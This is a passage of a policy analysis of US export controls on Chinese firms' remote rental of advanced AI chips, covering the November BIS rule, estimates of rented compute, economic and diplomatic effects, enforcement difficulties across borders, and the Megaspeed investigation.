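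The May guidance leaves the matter unsettled. It let operators continue using their chips only if the operators were genuine and otherwise complied with the EAR, and whether they met those conditions is in dispute. It also did not rule out enforcement over a sale that should have had a license.

### How easily could BIS undo the rule?

A later administration could repeal the rule about as quickly as this one issued it, because ECRA's exemption from public comment applies to loosening controls as well as tightening them. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the exemption in January when it loosened the policy on H200 sales.

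BIS might not need to repeal the rule, since it could stop enforcing it, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS could also use case-by-case review to approve nearly every application without changing section 744.24. This would be less visible because license decisions are generally confidential, so outsiders might not notice for some time.

The current administration could also soften the rule as part of a deal with China. It issued the rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during what Tang calls a fragile trade truce. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A day later, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

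Passing the Remote Access Security Act would not protect the rule from any of this. A Secretary of Commerce who opposed the policy could decline to make the finding of serious risk that both versions require, or could grant the licenses. To make the restriction outlast an administration, Congress would have to write it into law, including the threshold and the list of customers, and then keep the threshold up to date.

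## What Chinese firms gain from rented chips, and what cutting them off costs

The value of restricting rentals depends on how much computing power Chinese companies rent and how easily they could replace it. BIS gave no figure for the amount rented when it issued the November rule, but researchers have estimated a total from journalists' reports of several large deals. Claims about the effects of a cut-off are mostly predictions so far, because the rule is only weeks old and gives data centers with existing Chinese customers until February 2027 to get a license.

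### Documented rentals

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the two cases with the clearest numbers. In December 2025, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a cloud company in Japan. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up training AI for finance and science, was using about 2,300 chips of the same generation, Blackwell, in an Indonesian data center. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on unknown numbers of Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

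There is less evidence about data centers in the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole* summarizes a report in The Information, based on anonymous sources, that ByteDance rented Nvidia's best chips from Oracle in the US and that China Telecom made similar arrangements with other providers. City Journal adds that iFlytek, a government-backed voice recognition company, trained models on Nvidia's A100 chips through a cloud provider.

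| Chinese company | Location of the chips | Chips | Date of deal or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Unclear | A100s, number unknown | By 2024 |
| ByteDance | United States | Nvidia's best at the time, number unknown | 2024 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | November 2025 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | December 2025 |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Southeast Asia | Nvidia chips, number unknown | By May 2026 |

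Tencent's deal is big enough for serious training. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2025 rule on model weights, in

10^26 ÷ (15,000 × 2,250 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 7.4 million seconds, or 86 days

INF Tech would need about a year and a half, assuming its chips are B200s. Tan argues that the company has enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is right for the largest models. A training run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, roughly where the frontier may have been in early 2026, would take more than 200,000 B200s to finish in 90 days. But in under three weeks, INF Tech could perform as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's training took, so even a fairly small rental can produce a useful model.

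### How much Chinese companies rent in total

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. In 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk used this unit to add up everything available to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at these figures:

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
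|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

On these medians, Chinese companies rent about 36 percent of the computing power they can use. To estimate the rented part, ChinaTalk listed known projects and gave each a range of possible sizes. INF Tech's range is narrow because its chip count is public. The biggest unknown among these projects is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also added a multiplier for unreported deals. The multiplier is largely guesswork, and ChinaTalk calls this part of its count "the mother of all uncertainties". ChinaTalk then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from all the ranges.

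A companion article by ChinaTalk worked from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also reached about 2.8 million. Its author did not know the first result while working, but acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The match also supports only the total and provides little evidence of how much of it is rented.

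King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead set upper and lower limits on how many chips Chinese companies rent. Chip companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025. King subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and the chips that leading American AI labs use. After further adjustments, about 9 million remained for anyone in the world to rent. Chinese companies cannot be renting all of these, so the upper limit is not very informative. The lower limit, 670,000, comes from press reports and company statements, and King thinks the real number is probably close to it.

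Rentals could increase China's computing power in 2026 by "at least 60 percent", according to IAPS, but a third to a half seems a safer estimate. The IAPS figure uses King's lower limit of 670,000 rented H100-equivalents and implies that China has only about 1.1 million of its own, which probably leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million with smuggled chips included, so King's 670,000 would add 37 percent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of roughly 2 million, about a third of them smuggled, which would make the increase about 33 percent. ChinaTalk's own higher estimate of rentals would add 56 percent.

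The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that Chinese companies could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, with a range of 1.97 to 3.91 million for the later date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The Russian site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported the projection in October, before the November rule, so it presumably shows what Chinese companies would have rented without the rule.

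Several estimates are around a million or slightly less, but King and ChinaTalk both depend heavily on press reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Cloud providers could replace these estimates with a measurement but have not. The four largest American providers would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and King knows of no provider that gives the US government this figure. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency began mapping the rentals in August 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

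### How far a cut-off would set Chinese developers back

Representatives Lawler and Moolenaar and other supporters of a cut-off argue, mostly correctly, that rented chips do the same work as the chips China cannot buy. The delay in communicating with distant data centers should not prevent large-scale training, because the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the building, and engineers in Shanghai can easily wait an extra fraction of a second for a progress report. A reader made this point under a ChinaTalk article that cited the delay as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented chips for such training. The reader suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The more serious limitation is that the million rented chips are spread over many sites, so no company can use them all to train one model.

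Chinese developers appear to be short of computing power. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan said that limited access to computing power constrains Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, and blamed both American export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the gap in computing power would remain even if Chinese firms could buy every chip they could afford.

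The companies' behavior also suggests that they would struggle to replace rented chips. A few days before the November rule, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Citing three unnamed people, Reuters said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity and smaller labs were considering doing the same in Southeast Asia.

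The most detailed forecast comes from a research firm, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, under two policies. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips but steers them to the largest American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, it enforces controls on rentals and smuggling and also withdraws the licenses for H200 sales to China. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from 6 times China's computing power to 12 times. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself:

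| Chinese chip production by 2030 | US lead, transactional policy | US lead, strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

The doubling in 2027 would come from all three measures together, so supporters of the Remote Access Security Act cannot credit it to limits on rentals alone. If Chinese companies lost every rented chip and ChinaTalk's 36 percent share still applied, a sixfold lead would grow to about ninefold. The November rule will achieve less because it does not cover smaller rentals or data centers in the United States.

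Companies will also adapt. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects Chinese labs to train more models at home and run them in foreign data centers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This would help a company stay below the rule's threshold, since it can run models on many small clusters. It could then use more of its chips in China for training and recover part of what it had lost.

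People also disagree about how much it would matter to extend the US lead over China by a few years. Rhodium Group traces this to a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others who favor strict controls think that whoever achieves it first may gain a decisive advantage, and that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development and thinks that tighter controls would mainly push China to make its own chips. Both companies have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and Nvidia sells the chips they use. If Anthropic is right about the technology, even a temporary setback for Chinese labs could matter a great deal. On Huang's view, the situation in 2030 matters more than the one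 in 2027.

### Dependence and surveillance

According to Tan, Nvidia contends that broad access to American computing power ties foreign developers to American technology. City Journal supported the ENFORCE Act in 2024 but similarly noted that the cloud keeps Chinese companies directly dependent on American infrastructure. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) argues that the US government chose to allow the Malaysian route and had good reasons for doing so.

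Chinese companies that depend on rented chips are easier for Washington to threaten. Tan warns that Washington "can pull this lever only once", so using it early would give up future leverage for a small gain. The dependence has not stopped Beijing from requiring Chinese technology companies to use more domestic chips, and Beijing responded without much enthusiasm when the Trump administration offered H200s. Tan also points out that renting weakens Washington's leverage over chip imports, because Beijing has less need to bargain for them while its companies can use better chips abroad.

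This argument is stronger against an immediate ban than against the Remote Access Security Act. The act would give Commerce a power it could choose not to use, and Tan suggests that merely having it could help win concessions. Without that power, Washington cannot credibly threaten to end ordinary commercial rentals in the United States.

Renting might also help American intelligence agencies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but they could. But most of the documented rentals are in Asia, some of them with non-American providers. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centers there because the US government can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

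The intelligence argument therefore supports moving Chinese customers to American clouds, as in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario, more than it supports leaving rentals in Malaysia unrestricted. A reporting requirement would also show what Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk recommends that cloud providers identify their customers to the government, even if the government does not block those customers.

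### Could Huawei fill the gap?

If Chinese companies lose their rented chips, Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, could not supply nearly enough to replace them in the near term. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, puts the figure at 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027.

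SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Huawei. It calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of dies a year if it devoted all its advanced production lines to Huawei's Ascend chips. But a die is only the processor, and a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data quickly enough. Epoch AI identifies this memory as the main limit on Huawei's output. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei might produce around 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. The two forecasts are compatible because China could have plenty of processors but too little memory for them.

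ChinaTalk's figures support the same conclusion. Huawei's two main AI chips have given China about 700,000 H100-equivalents since early 2024. To replace the rented chips, Huawei would have to deliver additional chips equal to almost 1.5 times that total.

Foreign data centers cannot easily switch to Chinese chips yet either, because Chinese suppliers have very few to export, as Tan acknowledges. The risk that they will switch grows later in the decade. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, although it thinks Huawei's chips will still trail Nvidia's by three to four years. A data center owner in Thailand might then choose a slower Chinese chip over one that comes with American license conditions. Restrictions on rentals would make that choice more likely, but Beijing would build up its chip industry with or without them.

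### Lost business

The early commercial effects look large. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. Nvidia has reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put related loans on hold. The SemiAnalysis article, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), says suppliers and investors are slowing or halting anything related to China.

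No second source has confirmed the $12.58 billion, but it is plausible. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 per B200. At that price, contracts for all the rented computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate would be worth about $33 billion, and the business SemiAnalysis counts would be a bit over a third of that. The comparison is rough because contracts differ in length and older chips rent for less.

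The figure also overstates the permanent loss to American companies. Some of the deals are only waiting for licenses. Much of the rental income goes to foreign data center owners, and Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere as long as other customers want them. BIS evidently thinks there is such demand, since it requires exporters of H200s to China to show that American buyers will not have to wait longer. In a glut, the lost Chinese business would matter much more.

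A cut-off would reduce revenue for Nvidia and the data centers, but it might increase revenue for American model developers. Chinese models that run on rented Nvidia chips compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's for customers, and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread. Nobody seems to have estimated how much American developers might gain.

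The countries that host the data centers have fewer ways to make up their losses. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing power under contracts of five to seven years. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Tan expects rental controls to cause friction with these governments, because the controls extend American authority over data centers in their countries.

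BIS included Malaysia among the five countries with a general license requirement even though Malaysia had promised to prevent evasion. American companies are largely exempt from the requirement. Together, these decisions may make other governments question how reliable a supplier the United States is and whether they benefit from cooperating with it.

In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) called themselves "strong believers in some restrictions" in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, but warned that poorly designed ones would damage American interests. The evidence so far suggests that this warning fits the license requirement for five whole countries better than the limit on Chinese customers, because the requirement also delays chips for Malaysian banks and Brazilian universities, most of which have nothing to do with China.

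### Beijing's response

China objected the day after BIS announced the rule. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement named a specific countermeasure.

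China has carried out such threats before. In 2025 the United States extended export controls to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its restricted lists. Partly in response, and partly because of American tariffs, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths. Both sides then suspended their measures for a year. Tan notes that China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need. Cutting off these supplies again could easily hurt the United States more than losing the rental business would. This harm is also the hardest to predict, because it depends on how much Xi and Trump want to protect their truce.

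## Detecting and proving violations across borders

Large, careful companies will probably obey the November rule even if nobody monitors them. The harder cases involve customers who hide their identities and data center operators who don't want to know who their customers are.

### A rental through three companies

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants 2,000 H100s for a training run. It sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, which rents the chips from a reseller. The reseller has reserved them in a data center in Malaysia, and a Malaysian company owns both the building and the chips. The chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 32 million, far above the 12 million at which section 744.24 requires a license, but nobody applies for one.

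In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on rented Nvidia chips. Their employer rented the chips through a local company with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The arrangement was probably legal then, but a rental above the threshold would now need a license.

Several companies could notice that something was wrong, but each sees only part of the arrangement:

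| Who | What they can see | What they must tell BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Server seller | The buyer, the number of chips and the delivery address | The details in its license application, for new shipments to Malaysia |
| Data center owner | How many chips the reseller's customers use, their electricity use and network traffic | Nothing routine, but it must apply for a license if it knows of the forbidden use |
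| Reseller | The subsidiary's name, contacts, payments and login addresses | Nothing routine |
| Banks | Money moving from Shanghai to Singapore and on to the reseller | Nothing directly; they report suspicious payments to financial authorities |

The owner is best placed to see what the chips are doing. The 2,000 chips fill 250 servers and can draw about 2.5 megawatts. A training run keeps nearly all of them busy day and night for weeks, while a service that answers users' questions usually has busier and quieter hours, so the owner can often tell that somebody is training a large model without looking at any data. But electricity use does not show who the customer is, and if the engineers connect through a server in Singapore, their network addresses will point to Singapore. If they bring the data in suitcases, there may be little network traffic to notice.

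The reseller is better placed to identify the customer. If the Shanghai parent owns the subsidiary directly, a cheap search of Singapore's company register will show it. If the parent owns it through a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, the reseller has to ask who owns the holding company. Singapore makes most companies record the people who ultimately control them, but only the authorities can see those records.

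A bank may see money arrive from Shanghai shortly before each payment to the reseller. If the payments are in dollars, an American bank may handle them too, and it must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. Since 2022, Treasury and BIS have asked banks to look for signs of export control evasion. But a parent company paying its subsidiary's cloud bill is usually legitimate, and it looks like ordinary business.

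BIS could ask Malaysia to let an officer visit the data center. The officer would count the chips and find all 2,000 where they should be. Location tracking, which the Chip Security Act would require, would also show the chips in the right place. BIS would need the rental contracts and usage records to find this violation.

Tips are most likely to come from people who know about the deal, such as the reseller's employees. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate took up in May 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their information. That seems well suited to rentals, because outsiders have so little evidence of them.

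### Proving the case and punishing a foreign company

BIS would have to show that the customer's ultimate parent was in China, that the computing power exceeded the threshold, and that the supplier knew both facts. The reseller will say its customer was Singaporean, and the hardware's owner will say it dealt only with the reseller.

Neither answer is a complete defense, because knowledge under the EAR includes deliberately avoiding the facts. A reseller that rented 2,000 chips to a month-old company with no website would have a weak defense, while an owner who asked for ownership papers and received convincing forgeries would have a much stronger one. BIS could still pursue the reseller or the Shanghai developer, since the EAR also forbid causing a violation, lying to conceal one and evading the rules.

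Much of the evidence would be abroad. If an American company ran the service, a US court could order it to produce records stored in Malaysia. Prosecutors would normally need the Malaysian government's help to get records from a Malaysian company. They would be even less likely to get the Chinese parent company's records, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without Beijing's approval.

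BIS can hurt a foreign company without winning in court, by refusing licenses for the company's suppliers or adding the company to the Entity List. Either could ruin a data center that depends on Nvidia chips, so the Malaysian owner has good reason to cooperate once BIS contacts it.

The reseller has less to lose, because it may own little besides a contract and its owners can close it and open another company. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspends until November 9, 2026, "absent a future extension", the agency's 2025 rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms. Even if it were in force, that rule would not automatically cover a new reseller owned by the same individuals, unless they were listed themselves.

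Fines have a similar weakness. Renting 2,000 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour costs about $35 million, so a civil fine of twice the transaction's value could reach $70 million. BIS would struggle to collect it from a company with no American assets and no wish to buy from American suppliers again.

### Why a copied file is harder to trace

Suppose an employee at a foreign data center copies an American company's closed weights and sends them to a Chinese company on the Entity List. An 800-gigabyte file takes less than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. There is no shipment to inspect, and nothing is missing because the original stays in place. The best evidence may be a single entry in a network log, where an encrypted transfer can look like a routine backup.

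A large cloud rental requires a building full of machines and leaves months of bills, electricity readings and logins, which BIS can review after a tip. With stolen weights, investigators may have only suspicions based on how the recipient's model behaves. If that model runs on private servers, outsiders can compare its answers with the original's, but similar answers might come from distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's outputs.

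Controls on weights therefore depend mostly on what the developer does before anyone copies them. BIS recognized this by including storage standards in its 2025 rule. The rule's licensing requirement would have given prosecutors a charge to bring after a theft, but it would not have helped them find the copy.

### Making cloud companies identify their customers

In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and network addresses, and look for each account's real owners. Their foreign resellers would have had to do the same, and providers would have had to drop any that did not. Providers would also have had to report to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

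The proposal relied on two executive orders. President Trump had signed the first, on customer identification, at the end of his first term. The second was President Biden's AI order. Trump revoked it in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on training. The first order still supported the identity checks, but Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule.

Such a rule would have helped if an American cloud company had been in the chain, but it would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own chips through a local reseller. It would also have covered huge numbers of harmless customers, including people who rent one small server for a website.

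A rule for large rentals of AI chips would be much less burdensome. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer at the November threshold pays more than $1 million a month, and a provider should easily be able to find out who is paying that much.

The November rule partly does this by requiring data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This covers more than the license requirement, which depends on the location of headquarters. A 30 percent Chinese stake in a customer might not trigger the license requirement, but the data center is still supposed to find out about the stake and ask questions.

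BIS has not prescribed a standard set of checks, so law firms have offered their own guidance. Holland & Knight (2026) advises sellers to investigate customers' corporate structure as well as their headquarters. Morgan Lewis' *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* (2026) warns data centers against "false comfort" from standard contract clauses and customers' own certifications. In the Malaysian case, a form from the subsidiary stating that it is not Chinese would prove very little.

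BIS had also published warning signs in May 2025, some specific to data centers and IaaS providers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. One is a data center that cannot show it has the power, cooling and space for the chips it is ordering. That check helps detect smuggling, where the chips go elsewhere, but not the Malaysian rental, because the data center does intend to run the chips it orders.

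A data center that finds a violation through due diligence may have to stop using expensive chips, because the EAR generally forbid anyone to use, store or service an item that they know was supplied in violation of the rules. BIS promised relief from this rule for some existing chips in its May 2026 guidance, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains. BIS could encourage more companies to investigate by promising similar relief to those that report what they find.

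### The Cloud Security Act

Another reason for American cloud companies not to report a customer is that doing so may be illegal. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computing or storage to the public from voluntarily giving the government a customer's files or records. It has exceptions, such as emergencies that threaten someone's life, but a suspicion that a Singaporean customer is really Chinese does not clearly fit any of them. The law is less strict about disclosure to private parties, who may receive customer records other than the contents of communications.

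Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 9546, the Cloud Security Act, on June 30, 2026, to remove this obstacle. It went to the House Judiciary Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026). The bill would add exceptions to the 1986 law's rules on contents and records so that providers could report to Commerce suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

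Moolenaar described a stronger bill than the one he sponsored. In the press release *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), he said the bill would "require" cloud companies to protect national security by verifying their users' identity, but according to the same release, reporting would be voluntary. His description better fits a January 2026 draft, which would have directed the Commerce Department to make American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify foreign customers.

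The bill deals with a real legal problem but gives companies little reason to use their new freedom to report customers. A provider that reports a large customer may lose millions of dollars, and the customer can move to a competitor that asks fewer questions. The report also shows that the provider suspected something, which could count against it if BIS later asks why it kept serving the customer. Banks face similar incentives, so Congress made reporting compulsory for them. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023.

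Compulsory reporting could produce millions of reports, more than BIS could read, because companies that fear punishment tend to report almost everything. Requiring companies to identify only customers above a high computing threshold would produce far fewer reports, and more useful ones. Neither approach would help much with the Malaysian rental unless foreign operators also had to report, perhaps as a condition of their chip licenses.

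Privacy is a stronger objection to the bill than to customer identification because, under the bill, a provider could hand over the contents of a foreign customer's files on a suspicion that no judge had reviewed. BIS seldom needs those contents to establish who rented the chips and how many. Congress could allow reports on identity, payment and the amount of computing used, and require a court order for the contents. That would also help American cloud companies' business in Europe, where the EU's highest court has twice struck down data-transfer agreements over the US government's access to personal data.

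### BIS's staff, budget and record

BIS has only several hundred employees for a worldwide job, and they also license and police exports of everything from machine tools to chemicals. Congress gave the agency about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026, which is roughly a fifth of the value of Tencent's contract for chips in Japan.

BIS has about a dozen export control officers abroad. As of 2025, one officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS carries out somewhat more than a thousand checks on foreign buyers a year across all products, so it cannot regularly visit every data center with advanced chips. Under the new license requirement for five countries, BIS will learn where more of the chips are going, but it will also have more applications to review.

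BIS's largest penalties have little to do with AI chips. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 over hard drives it sold to Huawei, and Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million in February 2026 over chipmaking equipment for China's SMIC. Both companies do extensive business in the United States, so BIS could easily find them and collect.

AI chip cases have mostly been criminal prosecutions for smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian company. Prosecutors alleged that some of the servers went on to China and that the defendants set up dummy servers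 to fool inspectors. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

Inspections are thus an imperfect check even on physical chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes other schemes in which companies misdeclared shipments or removed the chips from servers after an inspection. These cases show that investigators can prove smuggling, but they offer little evidence about rentals. No data center appears to have been punished in a public case for renting chips to a Chinese company.

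### What is known about Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose rentals helped prompt the November rule, shows how long an inquiry can take. Commerce investigators began examining the company in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request. No charges or court filings were public as of December 1, 2026. *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025) reported that Singapore's police were also investigating the company for possible violations of local law.

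One of three allegations critics make is that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. US officials noticed that the company had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* adds that a Chinese company with the same branding advertised jobs near Shanghai working on restricted Nvidia chips. This is good reason to investigate, but the missing chips could also be in storage or in undisclosed data centers.

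Another allegation is that Megaspeed is really a Chinese company. A letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2025) calls it a spin-off of 7Road, which the letter describes as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was headquartered in China, sellers would have needed a license from November 2023 to supply it anywhere in the world. Whether they needed one therefore depends on who owns Megaspeed, which counting chips would not establish.

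The third claim is that Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies. This seems to be true, but such rentals were generally legal before November 2026. Nobody has proved the alleged smuggling, and people are wrong to treat the rentals as proof of it.

Nvidia's own knowledge also matters because reported sales to Megaspeed run into billions of dollars, with Johnson mentioning reports of $12 billion in deals. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls. His statement does not show that any of the smuggled chips came from Megaspeed. A Justice Department official has said there is no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

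Nvidia's defense is that it did not know. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters Commerce sent to the company, which would show what officials told it. The defense would be much weaker if they warned Nvidia about Megaspeed and it kept selling. If they said nothing, the letters would raise more questions about Commerce. Senator Elizabeth Warren has already asked why "our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

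### Help from Malaysia and Singapore

BIS depends on foreign governments, which have their own priorities, for inspections and evidence. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Malaysia planned, at Washington's request, to track Nvidia chips into its data centers. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country. The permit rule helps against smuggling, but renting chips to a Chinese company breaks no Malaysian export rule if the chips stay in Malaysia. The trade ministry said it had seen no clear evidence of violations by Megaspeed, according to Crypto News Navigator.

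Singapore has shown that a government can help without enforcing American law. In early 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the country's law minister said the investigation was independent and began with an anonymous tip. The men were accused of lying to suppliers, which is a crime in Singapore regardless of US export rules.

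The same approach might work in the Malaysian rental if the subsidiary lied to the reseller about its owner. If the reseller knew the truth, it was not a victim of fraud, and Singapore might have nothing to prosecute.

Governments in the region can fairly object that the United States is regulating business between foreign companies on their territory. The usual reply, that anyone who buys American chips accepts American conditions, is reasonable for chips sold after November 2026, but less so for chips that companies bought when renting them to Chinese customers was allowed. These governments also face pressure from Beijing. When Malaysia looked into the reports about the engineers with suitcases, China's Foreign Ministry said it opposed "any act of coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China", according to Fortune (2025).

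Washington would probably get more help by offering something in return. It could approve chips faster for data centers that let BIS audit their large customers, wherever the owners are headquartered. The November rule instead reserves its main exception for American companies.

### Are rented chips easier to police than sold ones?

People who prefer renting chips to selling them point out that a provider can cut off a renter's access. Once smuggled chips reach Shanghai, BIS has almost no way to stop anyone from using them. If BIS learns of a prohibited rental in Malaysia, the chips' owner can end the developer's access the same day and rent the chips to another customer.

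That is an advantage, but only the operator can use it. BIS cannot shut off access itself and would have to persuade or threaten a Malaysian company, which works because the company wants more chips. The operator must also know which account to close. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans in June, so it shut off access for everyone. This is easier for a data center operator with a few dozen large customers, as long as it has checked who they are.

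Switching off a chip also does not undo the work it has done. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the 2,000 H100s could perform as many operations in about seven weeks as DeepSeek-V3's training required. The developer could then download the weights and let the rental end. To prevent that, BIS would have to identify the customer within weeks, but the American inquiry into Megaspeed has been going on since 2024.
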